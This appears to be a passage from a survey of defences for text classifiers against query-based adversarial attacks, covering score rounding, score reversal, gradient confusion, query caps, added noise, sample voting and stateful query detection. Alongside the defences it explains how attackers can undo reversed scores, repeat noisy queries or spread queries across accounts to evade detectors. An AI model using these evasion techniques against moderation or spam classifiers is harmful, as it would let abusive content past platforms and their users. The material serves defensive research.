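| Decimals | Score rounds to 1 above a sum of | Deletion of a +2 word has no effect above a margin of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
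| 4 | 9.9 | 11.9 |

Each decimal place that the service removes lowers these limits by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Amazon's scores appear to have four decimal places, since one sample value from AWS is 0.0006000000284984708, which is what a computer prints after storing 0.0006 with limited precision. Such scores would still distinguish 0.9997 from 0.9975.

An attacker can get around rounding by deleting several words at once. Removing the half of the review that contains two of the four favourable words leaves a sum of 4 and a rounded score of 0.98. Deleting a third favourable word then lowers the score to 0.88, while deleting a neutral word leaves it at 0.98. BinarySelect already removes halves of a text, so it needs little change to work this way. Single deletions are informative on far fewer versions of the text when the classifier returns only labels, because deleting a favourable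 word changes the label only once the other three are gone.

The service also has to round to a fixed number of decimal places rather than significant figures. In the review with a margin of 8, deleting a favourable word raises the score of the negative class from 0.00034 to 0.0025. Rounding to two significant figures would leave this roughly sevenfold increase visible.

Severity levels are a coarser form of rounding. If removing a word lowers a comment's severity from 5 to 4, the attacker can see the change on Microsoft's full scale but not on the shorter one, where both levels become 4. A fall from 5 to 3 is visible on both. Every boundary between levels gives the attacker another place to look for boundary texts. Suppose a classifier calls the example review "very positive" when the sum exceeds 2 and "positive" when it is between 0 and 2. This one extra level is enough to reveal both "superb"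 and "moving", because deleting either changes the answer to "positive", while deleting any other word leaves it at "very positive".

Rounding to two decimals barely affects honest users, because it changes each score by at most 0.005 and few operators set finer thresholds. Four levels are enough to sort comments into queues for human review but may be too coarse for researchers who want to measure a small change in average toxicity. It is uncertain how well rounding protects real text classifiers, because tests of text attacks compare exact scores with labels and leave out the levels of rounding in between. The attacks on language models' stated confidence suggest that even rough scores are useful to attackers, because the models first state that confidence in words such as "low" and "high".

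### Reversing the scores

A service can also return misleading scores on purpose. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called AAA, which changes the scores after the classifier has computed them without changing the predicted class.

AAA alters the margin between the logits of the two leading classes. Logits are the raw values that a classifier converts into probabilities. In the example review, this margin is the sum *s*. AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of width 6 and reverses the order within each one. In the simplest version, a margin *s* in an interval with midpoint *m* becomes 2*m* − *s*. The interval from 0 to 6 has midpoint 3, so a margin of 1 becomes 5 and a margin of 4 becomes 2.

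| Text | True margin | True positive score | Returned margin | Returned positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 3 | 0.953 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Without "thin" | 4 | 0.982 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Without "superb" | 1 | 0.731 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Without "moving" | 1 | 0.731 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Without "superb" and "moving" | 1 (negative) | 0.269 | 5 (negative) | 0.007 |

All five labels are still correct, but an attacker who ranks words by the fall in score now puts "thin" first and "superb" and "moving" last. The attacker also misranks synonyms. TextFooler would replace "superb" with "excellent", because "fine" and "grand" both appear to make the review more positive.

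Chen and colleagues tested AAA on image classifiers only. They most often used Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps each change that lowers the margin. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With up to 2,500 queries per image, the attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.09%, while the same classifier with AAA kept 80.59%. QueryNet, a stronger attack that also builds substitute models, reduced the accuracy with AAA to 49.63%. AAA increased the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

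Chen and colleagues also found that AAA improved calibration. The expected calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 5.42% to 4.30% for one classifier and from 8.37% to 7.38% for another. AAA searches for logits that give both the misleading margin and a well-calibrated confidence for the predicted class, which it gets by temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by the same number. The undefended classifiers did not have this correction, so the improvement may come from the scaling and not from the distortion.

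The result may not carry over to sentiment or spam classification. With many classes, AAA can alter the margin between the two leading classes and adjust the confidence separately by moving probability to or from the others. With two classes, the margin determines the confidence, so AAA cannot make one misleading and keep the other accurate. If it followed the misleading margin, a text with a true score of 0.525 would get 0.997 and a text with a true score of 0.997 would get 0.525. An operator who sent all texts below 0.6 to human reviewers would send many clear cases and miss the doubtful ones.

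### Attackers who know about the reversal

The table also shows that an attacker who suspects the reversal can undo it by starting with the words whose deletion raises the score most, "superb" and "moving". This needs no new queries, because the same deletions produce both rankings.

For images, Chen and colleagues found that searching in the opposite direction reduced the accuracy of a classifier with AAA from 81.4% to 57.3% after 100 queries. They therefore designed a second version in which the returned margin follows a sine wave around the true one, rising in some places and falling in others. With this version, accuracy was 78.3% under the usual attack and 76.4% under the opposite one.

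*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows that an attacker can weaken the sine version by reversing direction whenever progress stalls. It also proposes a replacement, DLD, which divides each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin rises, the returned margin rises in one strip and falls in the next, with a jump at the edge of each strip. An attacker who sees the returned margin fall therefore can't tell whether the true margin fell too.

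The next table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, after Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among four versions of the attack.

| Defence | Usual attack | Most damaging version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| AAA, simple reversal | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine wave | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| DLD | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The version of the attack that worked best against DLD sometimes accepts a change that seems to weaken the attack, so that it can escape from misleading scores. This makes it much less effective in general, since even the undefended classifier kept 61.5% accuracy against it. DLD therefore protected the classifier mainly by making the efficient versions of the attack useless. All these tests used ImageNet, so they don't show how DLD would affect an attack that replaces words.

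### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that builds on AAA. AAA reverses parts of the score scale without considering how the input affects the scores, whereas gradient confusion calculates how each part of the image affects each logit, then chooses scores that point an attacker in a different direction.

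Let *f* be the difference between the two highest true scores, and *f̃* the same difference in the returned scores. The defence tries to minimise

∇*f* · ∇*f̃* subject to Σ |*ỹ*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ| ≤ 0.5,

where *ŷ*ₖ and *ỹ*ₖ are the true and returned scores for class *k*. The product is largest when the two gradients point the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Solving this exactly is difficult, so the defence uses an approximation and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. If another class has ended up with the highest score, it restores the original winner. This keeps accuracy the same, and the extra calculations add about 15% to the time per answer.

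Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 and, after the comma, the average number of queries in successful attacks. One form of Square Attack limits the change to each pixel, and the other limits the total change to the image. SignHunter estimates whether to brighten or darken each part of the image, and BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels.

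| Attack | No defence | AAA, sine wave | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, limit per pixel | 99.4%, 112 | 43.4%, 82 | 30.7%, 11 |
| Square Attack, total limit | 87.8%, 466 | 9.8%, 175 | 4.2%, 21 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 230 | 32.1%, 177 | 14.5%, 72 |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8%, 235 | 66.8%, 290 | 38.6%, 270 |

The averages leave out failed attacks, so the lower figures don't mean that the defence makes attacks faster. The success rates are a better guide to how many queries the defence adds. In the first row, the attack succeeded on nearly every undefended image with an average of 112 queries. With gradient confusion, it failed on more than two thirds of images after 1,000 queries, so a typical image must need several times as many queries as before.

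Gradient confusion did not outperform AAA in every comparison. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, Square Attack with a limit per pixel succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA. With the better of two adaptive attacks, however, the success rates were 30.1% against gradient confusion and 40.5% against AAA.

The defence distorts scores more than AAA does. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in an image's scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA. The maximum was 1.25, well above the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because of the rescaling and the correction that restores the label. The main tests measured success rates, queries and accuracy, so they don't show the effect on calibration. Distortions of this size would be a problem for an operator who uses a threshold of 0.9, even if every label were correct.

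Javeri and colleagues tested their method only on images, and there is reason to doubt that it would work as well on text. They prove a lower bound on the probability that an attacker misjudges whether a small random step helped. The bound is θ/π minus a correction that grows with the size of the step, where θ is the angle between the true and the misleading gradient. On CIFAR-10, θ averaged about 25° to 28°, which gives a bound of 14% to 16% before the correction. Replacing a word is a large step, so the correction may leave no guarantee. Gradients also predicted the effect of whole-word changes poorly in the tests of DeepWordBug.

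The other reason is that many text classifiers have only two classes. If the returned scores are *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula that Javeri and colleagues use gives a gradient of

(2*p*(1 − *p*), −2*p*(1 − *p*))

with respect to the two logits. Changing *p* makes this gradient longer or shorter but never turns it, so the defence can't point the attacker in a new direction. It can only weaken the signal by pushing *p* towards 1. The limit of 0.5 on the total change allows it to raise *p* by up to 0.25. In the example review, the intact text's score would rise from 0.953 to 1, and the score without "superb" would rise from 0.731 to 0.981. The attacker would still see a fall when deleting "superb" and none when deleting "the". A service with two classes would need a method that reverses the order of scores, as AAA does.

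### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, DLD and gradient confusion all return the correct label along with the misleading scores, so an attacker who knows about the distortion can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack. Against such an attacker, these defences can protect a text no better than returning only the label. They may do worse, because distorted scores can still contain usable information, as the reversed ranking of "superb" and "moving" shows. Their advantages are that honest users still get scores and that attackers who trust the scores waste queries on the wrong words.

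Fu and colleagues state that DLD neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues also exclude such attacks, but argue that they are too inefficient to matter, because they need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. They base this argument on image classifiers, however, and LBA fooled BERT on most short movie reviews with only 50 queries each, though it sometimes changed the reviews' meaning. None of these three defences would have changed any label that LBA received from BERT, so LBA would have needed exactly the same queries.

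## Limiting, randomising and monitoring answers

To make a label-only attack more expensive, a service has to give fewer labels, give unreliable ones, or recognise the attack from its queries.

### Capping queries

OASIS, a label-only attack method by Chen and colleagues, uses at most 1,000 queries per text. It runs three existing attacks in turn, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Each attack starts from the original text and can use only the queries that remain. OASIS stops when it finds an altered text that receives a different label, has at most 10% of its words changed and has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

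The attacker chooses the sequence once, using a local model. With seven attacks to choose from, there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three. Chen and colleagues tested sequences on 100 movie reviews against their own BERT model, using a genetic algorithm to decide which to try. They kept the 11 that offered the best trade-offs between a high success rate and a low share of words changed. From these they picked the sequence with the highest value of

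*d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻),

where *d*⁺ is the distance to an ideal point that combines the best values of both measures, and *d*⁻ is the distance to a point that combines the worst. The winner was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. They call testing every sequence impractical, but a population of 30 over ten generations could involve about 330 tests, more than the number of sequences.

The table shows success rates against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1,000 queries.

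| Dataset | OASIS | HQA-Attack alone | VIWHard alone | TextHacker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 42.0% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 40.4% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| Yahoo | 56.5% | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| Yelp | 64.2% | 61.3% | 10.4% | 32.0% |

HQA-Attack accounts for most of these successes, and the other two attacks add between 0.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The order matters because the attacks share one query budget. A sequence that ran VIWHard before HQA-Attack succeeded on only 27.3% of Yahoo texts, presumably because VIWHard used up most of the queries. It is less clear why HQA-Attack followed by TextHoaxer and SSPAttack succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo texts, fewer than HQA-Attack alone, since HQA-Attack ran first in that sequence too.

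Chen and colleagues also tried budgets of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 queries on SST-2 and Yahoo. OASIS beat the other attacks at every budget, and its lead was clearer at the larger ones.

Comparing these results with those of Liang and colleagues, who attacked a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 100 queries per text, can show what a query cap prevents.

| Attack | Yelp, 100 queries | Yelp, 1,000 queries | SST-2, 100 queries | SST-2, 1,000 queries |
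|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each paper | 3.9% (PivotAttack) | 64.2% (OASIS) | 29.6% (PivotAttack) | 42.0% (OASIS) |
| LeapAttack | 3.4% | 58.8% | 25.1% | 35.4% |
| TextHacker | 3.7% | 32.0% | 26.4% | 18.7% |
| LimeAttack | 3.7% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 22.9% |

The two papers set different quality limits, so the gap between 3.9% and 64.2% does not measure the effect of the budget alone. PivotAttack's limit on changed words varies with the remaining budget, and Liang and colleagues list no minimum similarity among their settings. Extra queries should not make an attack worse, so the lower rates of TextHacker and LimeAttack on SST-2 are probably due to the stricter limits in the OASIS tests. On Yelp, every attack did much better with 1,000 queries despite those limits. A cap of 100 queries therefore seems to protect long reviews well and single sentences much less.

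This protection depends on the attacker wanting to change few words. With no limit on the number of words changed, LBA fooled BERT on nearly all Yelp reviews with 200 queries.

Charging for queries does little to deter attackers. Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 texts and accepts 60 texts a minute (both figures are invented). The full OASIS budget of 1,000 queries would then cost $1 and take 17 minutes, and 50 queries for LBA would cost five cents. The longest word search by Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, with 68,987 queries, would cost $69 and take 19 hours. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so only its rate limits could slow an attacker.

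A strict cap on queries is practical only for some users. A website that checks every comment may send thousands of texts an hour, so a moderation service can't limit it to 100 a day. The website can impose that limit on each person who posts, since few people write 100 comments a day. An attacker can still get more queries by opening more accounts or waiting.

### How noisy labels mislead an attacker

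A service can also add randomness, so that the same text sometimes gets different labels. The classifier could, for instance, add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum for the example review.

| Text | Sum without noise | Chance of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 3 | 99.9% |
| Without "superb" | 1 | 84% |
| With "grand" and "stirring" | −1 | 16% |

The noise rarely changes the predicted label of the original review, because the review's margin is large. The noise causes most errors near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks make most of their queries.

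The attacker who replaced all five content words found the influential ones by restoring each separately. With noise, each answer has a 16% chance of being wrong, so all five are right only 42% of the time. If the label stays negative by chance when the attacker restores "superb", the attacker keeps "superb" and ends up with a text that the classifier usually labels correctly. If the label turns positive by chance when the attacker restores "plot", an unnecessary change stays in the text.

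Repeating each query and taking the majority label reduces these errors.

| Repeats per word | Total queries | Chance that all five majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 42% |
| 5 | 25 | 85% |
| 9 | 45 | 96% |

The number of repeats rises steeply as the text gets closer to the boundary. If a single label is right with probability *p*, a majority that is right 95% of the time takes roughly

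2.7 *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)²

queries. This is about 65 for *p* = 0.6 and 270 for *p* = 0.55.

Attacks that mask random words are less affected because they already average over many labels. If each label is wrong 16% of the time, the difference that identifies "superb" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.34. The attacker then needs about twice as many masked copies to measure it as precisely.

Noise can also reveal information that a fixed label hides. Deleting "superb" from the original review never changes the noiseless classifier's label. With noise, this deletion produces a negative label 16% of the time, while deleting a neutral word produces one about once in 740 queries. An attacker who repeats each of the 11 deletions 20 times, using 220 queries, will probably notice the difference and recover the ranking that hiding the scores was meant to conceal.

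### Noise inside the model

AdvFooler, the defence that Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, propose, adds random noise to the input of every layer of the model:

*z*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ(*z*ₗ + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, νI).

Here *z*ₗ is the model's internal representation of the text when it reaches layer *l*, *h*ₗ is the calculation that layer performs, and ν sets the amount of noise. The operator raises ν until accuracy on ordinary texts falls by a chosen amount, which was at most 1% in the main tests.

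Hoang and colleagues compared it with two defences that randomise the words. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms, and RanMASK masks random words. Both combine the classifier's answers to many randomised versions of a text. The table shows results for BERT on IMDB against the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | TextFooler's success rate | Accuracy on original texts | Time to classify the test set |
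|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 92.1% | 75 seconds |
| SAFER | 45.6% | 92.1% | 1,772 seconds |
| RanMASK | 61.1% | 92.6% | 1,752 seconds |
| AdvFooler | 47.3% | 91.9% | 77 seconds |

AdvFooler protected BERT about as well as SAFER did, using a small fraction of the computation. It also raised TextFooler's average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. Ranking words takes the same number of queries with or without the defence, so the increase came from trying more replacements.

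Hoang and colleagues also tested a label-only attack that starts from a misclassified text. They submitted each finished text five times and used the most frequent label. The last column below can be calculated from the other two results, because the success rate is a share of the original accuracy.

| Noise scale | Success rate | Accuracy after the attack | Implied accuracy before it |
|---|---|---|---|
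| None | 38.1% | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 15.4% | 78.8% | 93.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 92.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.7% | 85.7% | 90.9% |

The strongest noise stopped 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. A service that checks a million texts a day would make about 33,000 more errors daily.

The attack in this test accepted each label as returned. Hoang and colleagues did not test an attacker who repeats queries, and they point out that each word's average importance would be similar to its importance without the defence. Judging each attack by the majority of five labels also favours the defence. A text that gets the wrong label 30% of the time usually counts as a failed attack, but a spammer who sends it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once.

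### Voting over samples of a text

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, describe a defence called Sample Shielding. It classifies many random samples of a text, each containing 30% of the words, and returns the majority label. The classifier needs no retraining, but each text requires 30 or 100 classifications instead of one.

One proposed explanation for why random sampling works is that attacks change few words, so many samples will miss the changes. This can't be the whole explanation for long reviews, because TextFooler changes about 13 words in an average IMDB review, and a random 30% of the words would miss all 13 only about 1% of the time. Sampling may also help by breaking up the combinations of words that caused the misclassification.

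In the main test, the attacker prepared each text on an exact copy of the classifier without the defence, then submitted it to the protected version. With BERT as the classifier, random word sampling cut TextFooler's success rate from 99% to 19% on IMDB and from 81% to 24% on AG News. Accuracy on the original texts fell from 91.3% to 86.8% on IMDB and from 99.6% to 94.5% on AG News. Sampling whole sentences worked better on IMDB, cutting the attack's success rate to 14% with no loss of accuracy, but AG News texts have too few sentences for this to work well.

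In a second test on 100 texts per dataset, the attacker's copy also used Sample Shielding. At the end of the search, TextFooler appeared to have succeeded against BERT on 78% of IMDB reviews and 45% of AG News texts. When the website classified the same altered texts with new random samples, the success rates fell to 6% and 8%. Across all the classifiers and attacks tested on these two datasets, apparent success rates ranged from 27% to 87%, but fell to between 0% and 10% with new samples.

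The drop is large because the attack stops at the first wrong vote, which is often due to chance in the sampling. Suppose each altered text has a 2% chance of being misclassified in any one vote. An attack that tries 100 such texts has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong label, but the text that produced it still has only a 2% chance of being misclassified in the next vote. An attacker could avoid this mistake by repeating promising queries. The attacker could also ignore the defence and search on the unprotected copy, so the 19% and 24% from the first test are better estimates of the remaining risk.

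Rusert and Srinivasan tested only attacks that use scores. An attack that restores words would run into the same unlucky votes, and might keep a restored word that has to be changed to fool the next vote. They also did not test very short texts, where sampling could seriously reduce accuracy. If each sample contains three of the example review's 11 words, only 49% of samples include "superb" or "moving", so the vote would get the unaltered review wrong more often than right.

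### Recognising similar queries

Rusert and Srinivasan assumed that attackers work on a copy because a website could easily spot hundreds of nearly identical texts. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this kind of monitoring for neural classifiers. The defence stores earlier queries and uses a neural network to check whether new ones are suspiciously similar to them.

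*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is a faster version for images. It rounds the pixel values, so tiny changes disappear, and cuts the image into overlapping strips. It then turns each strip into a number with a one-way hash function and keeps 50 of these as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of an earlier image, Blacklight flags the query. The hash includes a secret value, so an attacker can't calculate the fingerprint in advance.

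Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The image attacks normally take hundreds or thousands of queries, far more than LBA uses on a short review, so Li and colleagues also simulated shorter attacks by keeping only some of the queries. Blacklight detected at least 89% of attacks with 50 queries, but between 31% and 100% of those with ten, depending on the type of attack.

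The same idea works for text, where programs have long used such fingerprints to find plagiarism and spam. The example review contains nine overlapping sequences of three words, and replacing "superb" changes three of them, so the other six still match. In a 152-word review, replacing one word changes at most three of 150 sequences. When an attacker restores words one at a time, each query differs from an earlier one by a single word, so a detector can match many of its sequences.

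Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) tested a detector of this kind on text classifiers and report in *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* that it detected over 99.9% of attacks by several methods. A high detection rate is useful only if honest users rarely trigger the detector, since a detector that flagged every text would also detect every attack.

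### False alarms and shared histories

False alarms are a bigger problem for text than for photographs, because people often submit nearly identical texts, whereas unrelated photographs are almost never that similar. Someone may change one word of a blocked comment and try again. Customers post the same review of several products, and campaign supporters send a standard letter with small changes. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, which makes comparisons between pairs of queries unreliable. A service that checks a million honest texts a day would flag 1,000 of them even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

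Changing a detector's threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved for a simple model that reducing false alarms lowers the highest detection rate a detector can guarantee. They found the same trade-off for Blacklight and another detector on two large image collections. For text, honest and attack queries can overlap completely, because an honest correction and an attack query may both change exactly one word.

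The number of similar queries is a better sign of an attack than how similar any two queries are. A person might revise a comment five times, while LBA may submit 50 versions of a sentence. A detector that acts only after ten similar texts would leave most honest writers alone and stop LBA early. It would not stop an attacker who has already learned which replacements work and needs only a few queries per text, as in the guided attack by Yu, Chen and He.

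A service can also examine how its scores change over a series of similar queries, even if it never shows customers those scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) combines this signal with similarity and reports a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for earlier detectors. Both rates are far above the 0.1% in Blacklight's own tests, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the queries used to measure it. Published work also shows that attackers who adapt to these detectors can evade some of them.

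Banning accounts does little against an attacker who has many. The detector from 2019 clears its history after each detection, on the assumption that the service bans the account responsible. When Li and colleagues simulated attackers who switched to new accounts, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. Blacklight and *MalProtect* (2023), a detector for attacks on malware classifiers, instead compare each query with those of all users. This catches an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts, but it also matches posts by honest people who share the same joke or petition.

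The service must then decide how to answer a flagged query. If it refuses, the attacker learns that the query was flagged. *AdvQDet* (2024), which describes a detector for images, suggests returning the stored answer for the earlier, similar query. If a text service did this, an attacker who restored "superb" in the altered example review would still see "negative" and wrongly conclude that the word doesn't matter. But the stored answer would also keep a comment blocked after its writer removed the one insulting word.
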